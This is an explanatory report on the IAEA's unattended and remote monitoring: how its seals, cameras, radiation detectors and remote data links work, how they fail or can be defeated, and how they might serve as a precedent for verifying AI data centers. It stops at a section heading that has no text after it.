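# IAEA unattended and remote monitoring as a precedent for AI data centers

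## What the IAEA verifies and why it leaves instruments in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator, defines them in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into nuclear weapons.

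Inspectors do much of this work in person, but they also leave behind seals on containers, cameras over storage ponds, and radiation detectors along the routes that fuel takes through a plant. An unattended monitoring system is equipment that records with no inspector present. Some of this equipment sends its data to IAEA offices, a process the IAEA calls remote data transmission. People who draft agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently proposed similar equipment for data centers, the buildings that house the chips used to train and run AI models.

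### What a state declares and what inspectors check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The host state, where a plant is located, must keep accounts of that material, report what each plant holds and what enters and leaves it, and describe the plant's design. The operator, the company or agency that runs the plant, provides the underlying figures.

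Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. According to a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), they confirm the inventory on site, take samples, review operating records, and return later to collect camera recordings and check seals. They also look at the building. Georgia Tech notes that an extended hall for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) or a changed laboratory layout near a reactor can point to a weapons effort. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report it for non-compliance.

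These checks start from what the state has declared, so they can miss a plant built in secret. For that reason the IAEA offers an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news report on the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025, says that 182 states had comprehensive agreements and that 138 of them also had the protocol in force. For 75 of those 138, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it drew that conclusion only about declared material. Cameras and seals mostly support the narrower conclusion, since they are installed in places the IAEA already knows about.

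The IAEA drew no conclusion about eleven states for 2025 because it has stopped certifying what it cannot check. These states hold little or no nuclear material and still have an old form of agreement that suspends the IAEA's right to inspect them.

Some states accept much less than a comprehensive agreement. According to the IAEA's summary of its results for 2024, safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan apply only to particular items and plants. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA applies safeguards at selected facilities and the state may withdraw material from them on terms set by the agreement.

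### How much material, and how soon

No inspectorate can account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses a threshold called a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that fissile isotope. An earlier IAEA summary, which the American Nuclear Society republished, put the material under safeguards at 212,814 significant quantities, so a diversion large enough to matter could be less than one part in 200,000 of the total.

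The standard also includes a deadline for detection. Catching a diversion is of little use once the bomb exists, so the IAEA bases its traditional detection goals on rough estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon component. Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium might take days or weeks, and the goal is to detect its loss within a month. The goal is three months for spent fuel, because a state would first have to extract the plutonium chemically, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

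The time limit for each material largely determines how often it must be checked. If the limit for a store of separated plutonium is one month, someone has to confirm about twelve times a year that a significant quantity has not gone missing. A pond of spent fuel needs about four checks a year, and a store of low-enriched uranium needs perhaps one.

The IAEA has since made this scheme more flexible. Its annual report to member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), describes a method that looks at the whole state instead of one plant at a time. Analysts map the routes by which the state could acquire weapons material, such as further enriching declared low-enriched uranium in a secret plant. They estimate how long each route would take, using standard processing times for a model clandestine facility. Routes of two years or less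 count as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. The IAEA checks the short routes, and those that involve the most sensitive material, more often and more intensively.

By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the refined method to 45 states, each with an additional protocol and a clean record. The average number of visits a year stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. As with the older deadlines, though, the faster a state could misuse something, the more often someone has to look at it.

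The IAEA has few inspectors for the number of sites it covers. In October 2022 it put its core group of regularly deployed inspectors at about 275, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. By its own count, its staff spent 14,066 days in the field during 2022, or about eleven days per location. A large plutonium plant takes far more time than that and a university laboratory far less, but the average shows how little of a plant's working year inspectors can observe.

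### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors can avoid measuring the same material twice by sealing it after the first measurement. Suppose an operator loads spent fuel into a heavy storage cask. Inspectors verify the fuel as it goes in, seal the lid, and record the identity of both seal and cask. If they return a year later and find the same seal unopened and no new hole in the cask, the fuel must still be there and the original measurement stands. Nobody has to reopen the cask, which would require moving it to a shielded cell because the fuel would give a lethal dose of radiation.

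The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record showing that an item already verified has not moved or changed since. The seals, walls and cameras that maintain it are called containment and surveillance. A camera shows whether anything in a room has been moved, just as the seal shows whether the cask has been opened. If the recording shows no crane movement over the storage pond between two visits, nobody lifted fuel out.

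Two limits of continuity of knowledge matter for any attempt to copy it. First, it preserves a measurement but cannot replace one, so somebody has to establish at the start what is in the cask. If the contents were declared wrongly, even a perfect seal will not reveal the error. Second, continuity is easily lost. If a seal snaps, or a camera goes dark for long enough that someone could have emptied the cask, the IAEA no longer knows what is inside. That is not evidence of theft, but inspectors have to measure again even if nothing has happened.

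The war in Ukraine has tested this method. In 2022 it stopped transfers of spent fuel from three Ukrainian nuclear power plants to a central dry store at Chornobyl, which have since resumed. Safeguards at the store rely on unattended monitoring with remote data transmission. The IAEA said in its 2025 report that unattended equipment and remote data collection played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors had difficulty getting access, especially in Ukraine.

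Even with equipment in place, the IAEA could not verify some of the nuclear material in Ukraine because of conditions beyond the country's control, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It could therefore draw a conclusion on Ukraine for 2025, but not the broader one that covers all nuclear material. In Iran, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities.

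### How instruments came to stand in for inspectors

The early equipment was simple. Metal seals held a wire closed, and inspectors had to take them back to Vienna to check for tampering. Film cameras took one frame every few minutes. Inspectors collected the reels on their next visit, so an event in front of the camera, or a stopped camera, could go unnoticed for months.

Over time, inspection visits alone became inadequate for some plants. Large reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants move plutonium through automated lines continuously, so observing all of it in person would require inspectors on site around the clock. Canadian-designed CANDU reactors are refueled while running, so they have no yearly shutdown when an inspector could count the fuel. According to the IAEA, a typical CANDU reactor has around 20 IAEA sensors, and unattended systems can work in areas too radioactive for people.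 Meanwhile, from the mid-1980s, member states held the IAEA's regular budget close to zero real growth for most of two decades. Instruments were the obvious way to help inspectors cover more and larger plants with nearly the same budget.

Digital equipment, which spread during the 1990s, made remote monitoring possible. A digital image can carry a code that reveals later alteration, and it can be sent over a telephone line. The IAEA and several member states ran trials of remote monitoring during that decade, and routine transmission began in 1998. The additional protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, requires states to allow these transmissions.

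Remote transmission means that inspectors don't have to travel to collect data. It also warns the IAEA early when a device starts to fail, which in the film era it could learn only from a spoiled reel. Inspectors still have to travel to measure fuel, replace seals and look behind doors, and they still have to review the recordings. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* (Wagman and Nicula-Golovei) describes plants where several camera systems together produce large amounts of data for inspectors to review. Some of the inspectors' work has moved from the plant to a desk, and the IAEA is now trying to reduce that work too. By mid-2025 it had authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada.

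The practice is still spreading. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved remote transmission for routine use at the power reactors of the United Arab Emirates. The agency's draft plan for monitoring a plutonium fuel plant under construction in Japan relies on unattended measurement almost throughout.

### The equipment in place

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the newest totals, which come from a video the IAEA showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026. They do not include the number of facilities that send data remotely, for which the latest figure is the IAEA's for 2023, or the number of unattended radiation monitoring systems, for which the count is about ten years old.

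| What | Count | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in which the IAEA applied safeguards | 190 | 2025 | El Balad |
| Facilities and other locations with field verification | over 1,400 | 2025 | El Balad |
| Seals verified | over 24,000 | 2025 | Xinhua |
| Surveillance cameras | nearly 1,400 | 2025 | Xinhua |
| Facilities monitored by remote data transmission | 165 | 2023 | IAEA |
| Unattended radiation monitoring systems | about 160, with 700 detectors and sensors | about 2016 | IAEA |
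| States with IAEA safeguards equipment on their territory | 59 | June 2025 | IAEA |

At most 59 states can be sending data. Remote monitoring is less common than its reputation suggests, and is used at about one location in eight. Most of the other locations hold too little nuclear material, or material of too little use for weapons, to justify installing it.

The IAEA now monitors more facilities remotely but uses fewer cameras. The summary that the American Nuclear Society republished lists 1,563 cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities. By 2023, the number of cameras had fallen by about 12 percent, to 1,376, while the number of remotely monitored facilities had risen by a fifth.

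By June 2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment on its register, including laboratory and computer equipment in Vienna. They had cost over €259 million, while the department's regular budget for 2022 was €152 million. The department expects that from the late 2020s replacing ageing equipment will cost more than member states have contributed in the past. Madden reports that in July 2026 Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, described its working conditions as more complex, more technologically demanding and more financially strained than ever before.

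### Why the precedent matters for AI in 2026

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 for international agreements on AI would place cameras, seals and inspectors in data centers to verify how states and companies use their accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models. No such treaty exists. The drafters look to the IAEA because it has kept instruments in nuclear plants for decades, under agreements with nearly every state, and has a long record of what those instruments cost and how they fail. The precedent is politically limited, however, because the IAEA built its most thorough safeguards in states that had given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which together host most of the world's large AI data centers, admit it only to selected facilities. A treaty covering all their large data centers would require both countries to grant more access than they have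 ever given the IAEA.

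## Sealing containers and equipment

A seal shows whether someone opened a container while the inspectors were away, which makes it difficult to open the container in secret. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) compares a seal to the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle. Anyone can tear the foil, but the next person will see the tear. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the IAEA's handbook of its instruments, stresses that the agency's seals provide no physical protection. Inspectors remove the most common type with wire cutters, and anyone else could do the same. North Korea and Iran have both broken IAEA seals openly.

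Inspectors check that nobody has opened and reclosed a seal (its integrity) and that it is the one the IAEA fitted, not a copy (its identity). They use seals on fuel casks, hatches to rooms, important plant equipment such as valves, and the housings of the IAEA's own cameras. Richter notes in *Containment and Surveillance* that, under the safeguards agreement for European Union states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA may apply seals only where the parties have agreed to them and written them into the detailed arrangements for the plant.

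### The container, the hinge and the cable

The IAEA treats a container, the wire or cable that closes it, and the seal as one sealing system. Inspectors have to examine all of it before they can conclude that nobody got in, because someone can open a steel cabinet without disturbing the wire through its hasp. They could take the pins out of the hinges, or cut through the back panel and weld it up again. A server rack with a sealed front door and removable side panels would have the same weakness.

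The container is often the hardest part to check. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US laboratory that designs seals, calls container verification a complex issue that still lacked sufficient attention. Part of the difficulty is that plant operators choose the casks, vaults and shipping containers, so the IAEA has to verify many designs it had no say in. It has more control over the cabinets for its own instruments, for which it had one approved design.

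Cables can be a weak point too. Some sensors cannot attach a code that would reveal changes to their data, so someone could tamper with the signal on its way to the recorder. In some of these cases, the cable must run through metal conduit, which inspectors check visually for damage. Sandia National Laboratories wanted a better method.

The IAEA has a laser system that maps part of a container's surface, such as a welded joint, in three dimensions. The map shows cracks, pits and dents, and inspectors compare it with an earlier map of the same area. If someone has cut the metal and rewelded it, the two maps will not match. The IAEA reported that inspectors used the system on casks of spent fuel in Canada in 2024.

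### The metal cup seal

The most common IAEA seal is a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. The IAEA adopted it in 1966 from the US Internal Revenue Service. Brookhaven National Laboratory, another US laboratory, later developed ways of using solder to make it harder to tamper with. It has no electronics, and its life runs as follows:

1. Before use, staff record the seal's number and the marks inside its cap. These are random scratches and smears of solder, partly made by hand, which are very hard to reproduce.
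2. At the plant, the inspector threads a stranded wire through the hasp or around the item, puts the ends into the base of the seal, and snaps the cap shut over them.
3. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire, and packs up the cap, base and wire. If the container is to stay closed, it gets a new seal.
4. In Vienna, staff compare the marks inside the cap with the earlier images. A match shows that the seal is the one the IAEA fitted. They also look for signs that someone opened the capsule or cut and rejoined the wire.

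The seal is cheap and quick to fit and remove, so inspectors spend less time next to spent fuel. Most of the work is inspecting the seal after it has been removed. The IAEA was checking about 20,000 metal cups a year when it published its handbook, and it described their visual inspection as very labor-intensive.

The delay is a bigger weakness than the labor. By the time staff in Vienna find a problem, the inspector has put a new seal on the container and left the plant. The new seal can only show what has happened since then. Someone has to go back and verify the contents again, and by then the material may have been missing for months.

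### Fiber-optic seals checked on site

The Cobra seal does not have to be sent to Vienna. It replaces the metal wire with a loop of many thin plastic fibers. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the fibers at random. The inspector then shines a light into the ends of the loop and photographs the pattern of bright dots made by the fibers that still carry light. This photograph becomes the reference.

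On the next visit the inspector takes another photograph and compares the two. If they match, the seal can stay in place. Anyone who had cut the loop would have to rejoin the fibers in exactly their old positions to restore the pattern. The IAEA's later version of the seal also has reflective metal particles molded into its body, which form a second random pattern in the same image.

Cobra seals cost more than ordinary wire loops and take longer to install, according to Sandia National Laboratories, and they are sensitive to radiation. For fuel under water, the IAEA instead uses a sealing bolt that replaces one of the bolts in a container's lid. The sealing bolt contains randomly arranged metal discs and a pin that breaks when someone removes the bolt. An inspector sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt and compares the echoes with those recorded at installation. Because the discs are separate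 from the pin, an inspector can still identify a bolt after its pin has broken. These bolts are insensitive to radiation and can last for decades.

### Electronic seals

A metal cup seal or a Cobra seal can show that a door was opened, but not when or how often. That is enough for a cask that should stay shut for years. These seals work poorly on a storeroom that operators enter every week, because an inspector would have to come each time to attach a new one.

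The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) was the IAEA's answer. It works like this:

1. The inspector passes a fiber-optic cable through the door fittings and plugs both ends into a small electronic box.
2. The box sends a pulse of laser light around the loop about eight times a second. When the light stops coming back, it records the date and time.
3. When someone reconnects the cable, the box records that as well and resumes its pulses. The same seal stays in use.
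4. An inspector downloads the log with a reader, or the IAEA retrieves it remotely, and someone compares it with the operator's account of what happened in the room.

An opening during a declared fuel transfer needs no further explanation, but one at three in the morning with no matching entry does.

The log is only useful if nobody can rewrite it. The box therefore has switches that detect an opened housing and a layer of fine wire that detects drilling. If either is triggered, the box erases the cryptographic keys it uses to authenticate its data and can no longer produce a valid log. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, ensures the box always has enough power to do this. The cable can be more than a kilometer long, and up to 32 seals can share one connection.

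A seal's memory limits how often a door can open between readings. The previous electronic seal, which the IAEA began to retire in 2006, stored ten events, counting each opening and each closing separately. At one entry a day, that covers five days. In 1998 the IAEA asked for future electronic seals to store 1,000 events. That would cover at most 500 days at the same rate, because the memory also has to hold fault reports and inspectors' actions.

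### The new seals

The IAEA is now replacing both the metal cup and EOSS. In mid-2020 it published about 40 requirements for a new passive seal, one that needs no power while attached. It chose the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and which inspectors fit without tools. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, an inspector enters the seal's location in a handheld device and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters with the other details. At the next visit, the inspector takes new photographs with the same kind of device and can tell on the spot whether the seal is intact.

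The seal reader also stores who fitted the seal and who checked it, where and when. Inspectors previously tracked this by hand. The IAEA planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023 and eventually retire the metal cup seal, but in August 2025 it still described the replacement as gradual.

The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal is replacing EOSS and by mid-2025 was in use at eight facilities in four states. The IAEA finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

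Where many casks are stored together, the IAEA can use a laser curtain instead of sealing each one. The curtain monitors the boundary of the storage area and detects anything that crosses it. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed curtains at five facilities in four states. A failed curtain could leave every cask in the area in doubt, rather than the single cask affected by a broken seal, unless there are also cameras or other seals.

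### Which seal suits which job

| Seal | Who verifies it | When the IAEA learns of a breach | Main battery | Doors opened often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cup | Staff in Vienna, after removal | After the next visit | None | Poor: new seal each time |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | Inspector on site | At the next visit | None | Poor: inspector must reseal |
| Cobra fiber-optic seal | Inspector on site | At the next visit | None | Poor: inspector must reseal |
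| Ultrasonic bolt | Inspector on site | At the next visit | None | Poor: meant for long storage |
| EOSS | Inspector on site, or IAEA remotely | At the next visit, or about a day if read remotely | 2 to 3 years | Good: logs each opening |

The figure of about a day is an estimate that assumes the IAEA reads a seal every night, as it did the status of its other remote equipment in 2011. The IAEA puts the seal's battery life at two years, and Sandia National Laboratories puts it at three.

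Neither gives unit prices, so the seals can only be ranked roughly by cost. Metal cups are cheap and Cobra seals cost more. Electronic seals are probably the most expensive to buy, because few other customers need hardware this secure. Richter notes that member states help to develop such equipment so that the purchase price does not have to cover development costs. A reusable seal can still be cheaper overall for a door that is opened often if it saves enough inspection visits.

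The IAEA's published totals count the seals it verifies in a year, not the seals in place on a given day. In 2009 it removed and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 without removing them, about 28,200 altogether. The 2025 total was over 24,000, about 15% lower if the two counts cover the same kinds of seal. The latest figure for passive seals alone, from 2021, is more than 17,000.

The best breakdown by type is a Sandia National Laboratories estimate for around 2006. It put the IAEA's annual use at 30,000 passive seals, including about 18,000 metal cups and 12,000 adhesive strips, and 2,000 electronic seals. The adhesive strips are for jobs of a day or less. Electronic seals are reusable, so annual use understates their share of the seals in place, but the IAEA has clearly done most of its sealing with simple devices.

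### How sealing goes wrong

A broken seal often has an innocent explanation. A wire can catch on a trolley, or a technician may have to open a cabinet quickly to fix a fault. An inspector who finds the broken wire months later has no direct way to tell these cases from an attempt to remove material. An electronic seal helps because it logs when it was broken, and the inspector can compare that time with maintenance records. The IAEA's yearly totals do not show how many seals were broken or why.

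Making a seal more sensitive to tampering can also produce more false alarms. White and colleagues encountered this with a research prototype, which the IAEA does not use. Its transparent body contains colored beads that turn black when air gets in, so an inspector could see a breach at a glance. Of 83 prototypes, one turned black without any tampering and another four turned black when the team inserted the wire.

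Aging was a more serious problem. Every version with soft plugs for the wire to pass through darkened over time, and some looked tampered with within three to four months at room temperature. The IAEA requires seals to withstand up to three years at temperatures between −50 and +150 °C.

A wrongly attached seal is harder to discover because nothing looks broken. If the loop misses the part that holds the door shut, someone can open the door without disturbing the seal. Checking the seal's identity and integrity will not reveal the mistake, because the seal is intact. The reference photographs for the new passive seal might help if they show enough of the surroundings, but their main purpose is to identify the seal, so someone still has to check how the door opens.

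Electronic seals need more maintenance than a piece of wire because they run on batteries. If the main battery runs out, the seal stops monitoring the loop, which leaves a gap in the record even if nobody touched the door. The reserve battery lets the seal erase its keys but does not keep it monitoring the loop. The IAEA can connect long-term installations to external power, and a remote connection lets it detect a weak battery in time to replace it. These precautions seem to work, as the IAEA reported availability above 99.9% for its digital field equipment, including electronic seals, in the year to June 2025.

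A metal cup seal that an inspector collects once a year cannot by itself meet the IAEA's one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. However reliably the seal records a breach, the IAEA might not learn of it for up to a year. The IAEA has to collect the seal more often, use one it can read remotely, or add a camera.

### Testing seals against attack

All of this assumes that nobody can defeat the seal without leaving a trace. The IAEA has an independent body look for vulnerabilities in every sealing system and unattended monitoring system it authorizes, so that it can correct or compensate for them. Richter places this assessment before authorization for routine use, alongside tests of radiation resistance, usability and field performance. The assessment covers the hardware and built-in software, including the methods that protect the data. He recommends assessing the complete system,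 not just the encryption, because strong encryption doesn't help if someone can tamper with the sensor.

The assessors may come from a member state. For example, an Australian team evaluated the electronics of an IAEA surveillance camera in a project supported by Australia and Germany. Such teams give the IAEA access to expertise it might not have in-house, but other states have to trust that they report everything they find.

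The handbook describes this policy without giving the results for individual seals. There is good reason to withhold them, because a detailed report could serve as instructions for an attacker. But without them, outsiders cannot judge how hard a particular seal is to defeat. They know that the IAEA looks for weaknesses and tries to correct them, which is weaker evidence than a published test.

A seal that passes an assessment can also become less secure over time. White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals periodically and continuing to develop new designs, because the longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it. Similarly, someone who finds a weakness in a design can exploit it for as long as the IAEA keeps using that design. By this standard, the IAEA should have retired the metal cup seal, in service since 1966, long ago.

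The IAEA first tried to improve the metal cup seal. Around 2011 it was introducing laser scans of the metal surface, to make counterfeiting harder and identification less dependent on the human eye, and it planned an electromagnetic probe to find breaks in the wire. It then turned to a new design. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by IAEA staff, describes the metal cup as deeply ingrained in safeguards culture and the choice of a successor as a balance between cost, security and usability. Usability matters because inspectors have to be able to use the seal thousands of times a year.

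### Seals shared with other inspectorates and operators

In the European Union, the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) may both need to seal the same container. Euratom has its own safeguards system for civil nuclear material in its member states, and the member states without nuclear weapons are also under IAEA safeguards. The two organizations coordinate their work to avoid duplication. After 1990, both adopted the electronic seal that preceded EOSS.

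If two inspectorates share a seal, each must be sure that the other cannot forge the seal's record. A shared secret key makes this difficult, because anyone who can check a message with the key can also forge one. Public-key cryptography avoids the problem. The seal signs its data with a private key that never leaves the device, and each inspectorate checks the signature with a public key that cannot produce new signatures. EOSS authenticates its data with secret keys, although the IAEA had expressed a preference for a public-key system in 1998. The seal now replacing EOSS probably uses public-key cryptography, since its name includes the technical term for it, "asymmetric".

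Operators can also do some of the sealing. Sweden plans to ship its spent fuel from a packaging plant to an underground repository about once a day for several decades. Each transport cask will need a seal before departure and a check on arrival. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) concludes that sending inspectors to do all of this would place a heavy burden on the IAEA, and looks for seals that operators could handle themselves.

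As a limited precedent, the IAEA already allows operators or national authorities to attach an EOSS seal, provided that IAEA inspectors verify the seal before anyone detaches it. This check does not establish what was in a cask when the operator closed it, or whether the seal's cable went around the right parts. For some spent fuel casks, the operator therefore attaches the seal in front of an IAEA camera. The camera is connected to the electronic seal, so the system can record images when the operator attaches or removes it.

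## Filming inside plants and sending the data to the IAEA

Seals work for containers that stay closed, but much nuclear material sits in places that operators have to keep open, such as storage ponds and loading halls. The IAEA monitors these places with cameras, usually putting two or more in a storage area so that no part of it is out of view. Where the material would be hard to reach and measure again, the IAEA often uses two independent devices, such as a camera and a seal, so that a single fault can't disable both. In the year to June 2025, it approved a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

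According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, cameras work best in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for the removal of nuclear material. A crane moving over a quiet storage pond is easy to notice, but in a busy workshop inspectors would have to explain constant movement. A data center where technicians replace parts every day would have the same problem.

### The camera

The IAEA went from film to videotape and then to digital cameras. Its first standard digital model, the DCM 14, compressed each picture, encrypted it, added a code that would reveal any alteration, and stored a copy. The IAEA repeatedly looked for a commercial camera that could do this but found none it could use without costly changes.

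The current camera model is part of the Next Generation Surveillance System. Its optical sensor, critical electronics and cryptographic keys are in a sealed core that detects attempts to open it. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, an article from about 2016, describes three layers of cryptographic protection for the data. Other people can replace parts outside the core without casting doubt on the pictures, which helps when the IAEA shares a camera with another inspectorate or with the host state.

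Signing each picture protects the IAEA, because nobody at the plant can alter the picture without invalidating the signature. The pictures are also encrypted, which protects the operator by preventing outsiders who intercept them from seeing inside the plant.

A signature cannot prove that the scene in front of the lens was real. Someone could hang a photograph of the pond in front of the camera, and the camera would still sign the images. Around 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder for its DCM 14 cameras to counter this kind of attack, since a photograph would be much closer to the lens than the far wall.

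If the lights in the hall fail, the pictures show nothing, so the IAEA developed a battery-powered backup lamp. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a list of capabilities for which the agency seeks outside support, gives top priority to future cameras with features such as non-optical surveillance and less sensitivity to climate.

Replacing the old cameras has taken longer than the IAEA planned. In the handbook, the IAEA expected to start the work in 2012 and finish around 2020. In 2015 it expected to finish by 2019. In August 2025 it described the changeover as almost complete. The IAEA had about 1,000 cameras when it published the handbook. Replacing this fairly small stock of specialized equipment has taken more than a decade, long enough for several generations of accelerators to reach the market.

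### How often to take a picture

IAEA cameras take still pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. Gabor Hadfi, who headed the agency's surveillance team, explained that stills save battery power and are easier to process and analyze than film. The interval depends on what the camera monitors. Cameras in an enrichment plant take pictures more often than those in a storage area where moving anything requires setting up a crane first.

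The handbook requires the camera to record at least two pictures of any movement of the item, so that an inspector can see its direction. One picture of a cask halfway across a hall doesn't show whether it was arriving or leaving. The IAEA therefore sets a fixed interval between pictures that is well below the shortest time in which anyone could remove the item.

Suppose the fastest possible removal of a cask from a storage hall takes 30 minutes from the first visible movement until the cask is out of view. Taking a picture every 15 minutes guarantees two pictures of the removal, which is enough to show the cask's direction only if neither is spoiled. Taking one every ten minutes guarantees three, so two remain even if one is spoiled.

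This calculation uses the shortest time in which a cask could be removed, even if removal usually takes longer. If the operator installs a crane that can remove the cask in 15 minutes, pictures taken every ten minutes guarantee only one view of it. The IAEA would have to shorten the interval to five minutes to get back to three. It needs to know about the crane in advance, which is one reason inspectors keep checking a plant's design.

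Shorter intervals fill the camera's memory faster. One older IAEA camera could store up to 150,000 pictures on a two-gigabyte card, depending on compression. The table shows how long such a card would last.

| Interval | Shortest removal that still gives two pictures | Pictures per day | Time to fill the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | 86,400 | Under 2 days |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1,440 | About 3.5 months |
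| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 288 | About 17 months |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 144 | Almost 3 years |

A camera of this type taking pictures every ten minutes produces about two megabytes of data a day, which a dial-up telephone line can carry. Monitoring computer hardware would probably produce much more data. If a technician could take a server out of a rack and leave the camera's view within two minutes, the same rule would require pictures less than a minute apart.

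A camera can also take a picture when it detects a change in the scene or receives a signal from an electronic seal or a radiation detector. At one type of fuel plant, for example, neutrons from an arriving plutonium canister trigger a camera that records the canister's identity. Triggers save memory, but if there is no picture, an inspector cannot tell whether nothing happened or the trigger failed. When a camera takes pictures at fixed intervals, a missing picture leaves an obvious gap.

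### From picture to conclusion

A picture from a spent fuel pond goes through these steps before it contributes to a safeguards conclusion:

1. The camera signs and encrypts the picture and stores it. In a plant with several cameras, it can also send the picture to a recording cabinet elsewhere in the building.
2. An inspector collects the recordings on the next visit, or the IAEA receives them over a remote link.
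3. Review software checks the signature and decrypts the picture. Other checks look for missing pictures and for black ones.
4. The software compares pictures from the same camera and flags those in which something has changed.
5. An inspector looks at the flagged pictures and compares them with the operations the plant has reported. If the crane moved on a Tuesday morning and the operator reported a cask transfer for that time, the two records agree.
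6. If the operator reported nothing, the inspector asks for an explanation. If doubts remain, the IAEA may have to measure the fuel again.

A camera shows that a cask moved but not whether it held fuel. Inspectors therefore often review the pictures alongside data from radiation detectors. If the radiation level near a pond rises at 10:20, the picture from that time can show what caused the change.

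The IAEA wants software to review most of its pictures because there are so many of them. If each of its nearly 1,400 cameras took one picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 200,000 a day, or more than 70 million a year. Split evenly among the core group of about 275 inspectors, that would be more than 700 pictures each per day, including weekends, on top of their work in the field.

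### Machine learning in image review

Simple scene-change software reacts to any difference between two pictures. A person walking past or a lamp switched on can trigger it, and an inspector then has to dismiss the picture. Deep-learning software can learn to recognize particular objects, such as a transport cask, and ignore much of the rest.

By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorized deep-learning analysis at seven Canadian facilities and validated it for one in Japan. It reports that the method has substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on review, and it has built the method into its newest review software. With support from the European Commission, it is adding a tool for training models and another object-detection algorithm to complement its own.

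Missing a real movement is a worse mistake for such a model than flagging a harmless picture, because the inspector may never look at the picture that shows the movement, while checking a harmless one takes only a few seconds. A model that works well in one hall may also fail in another with different lighting or casks, so it makes sense that the IAEA authorizes the method for individual facilities instead of for all its cameras.

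People still draw the final safeguards conclusions. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) summarizes a January 2025 workshop where 30 outside experts met agency staff. It reports that AI already makes reviewing surveillance footage more efficient, but that it cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Participants also suggested further work, such as using models that handle both images and text to spot unexpected movements, and using AI to detect surveillance equipment that is starting to malfunction.

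The IAEA is also automating the review of data from other instruments. In the year to June 2025, it authorized a review package, developed jointly with the European Commission, for more than 20 additional facilities. An extension that processes data in nearly real time is under development for Finland's underground spent fuel repository. The IAEA is developing another such system for two facilities in Japan.

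### Sending the data to the IAEA

Remote transmission grew quickly once digital cameras were available. The IAEA had six remotely connected systems in 1999 and 233 in 2010, of which 140 were camera systems and 93 radiation monitors. It checks the costs and benefits of each proposed remote link, because installing one is not worthwhile at every reactor.

Inside the plant, cameras and detectors send their data by cable or radio to a central collection point. From there the data travel to Vienna or a regional office, usually over a commercial connection in the host state. The IAEA has used telephone lines, broadband, mobile networks and satellites. It can also use the plant's own computer network, keeping its traffic separate from the operator's.

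A commercial connection is acceptable because the IAEA does not have to trust the telephone company that provides it. The data pass through a virtual private network, an encrypted channel between the plant and the IAEA. The company or the host state can interrupt this channel, but neither can read the data, and the IAEA would detect any change to a signed picture.

The IAEA can bypass the host state's network with its own satellite connection, which has worldwide coverage through three antennas in Vienna. This makes it harder for a state to block the data unnoticed. But as with any link, the state can still stop the transmission, since the dish that sends the data is on its territory and needs electricity.

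The camera also stores its pictures locally. If the connection fails for a week, it keeps recording, and the IAEA can retrieve the pictures later. Older camera servers could run for about 48 hours without outside power, and a portable battery camera for up to 100 days. More recently, the IAEA has begun collecting data directly from cameras and sensors where it can. It reports that this and other changes have made transmission more secure, reliable and efficient.

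States sometimes want to see the data too. The IAEA generally does not give individual states detailed information from its equipment, but it makes exceptions case by case, with the approval of the head of the safeguards department. In 2009 it introduced an automated system for sharing this data. The operator or state authority first submits an encrypted declaration. If the declaration passes checks on, for example, data quality, the system releases the IAEA's data for that plant. Since the declaration comes first, the state cannot simply adjust it to match what the instruments recorded.

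### Why equipment status can matter more than pictures

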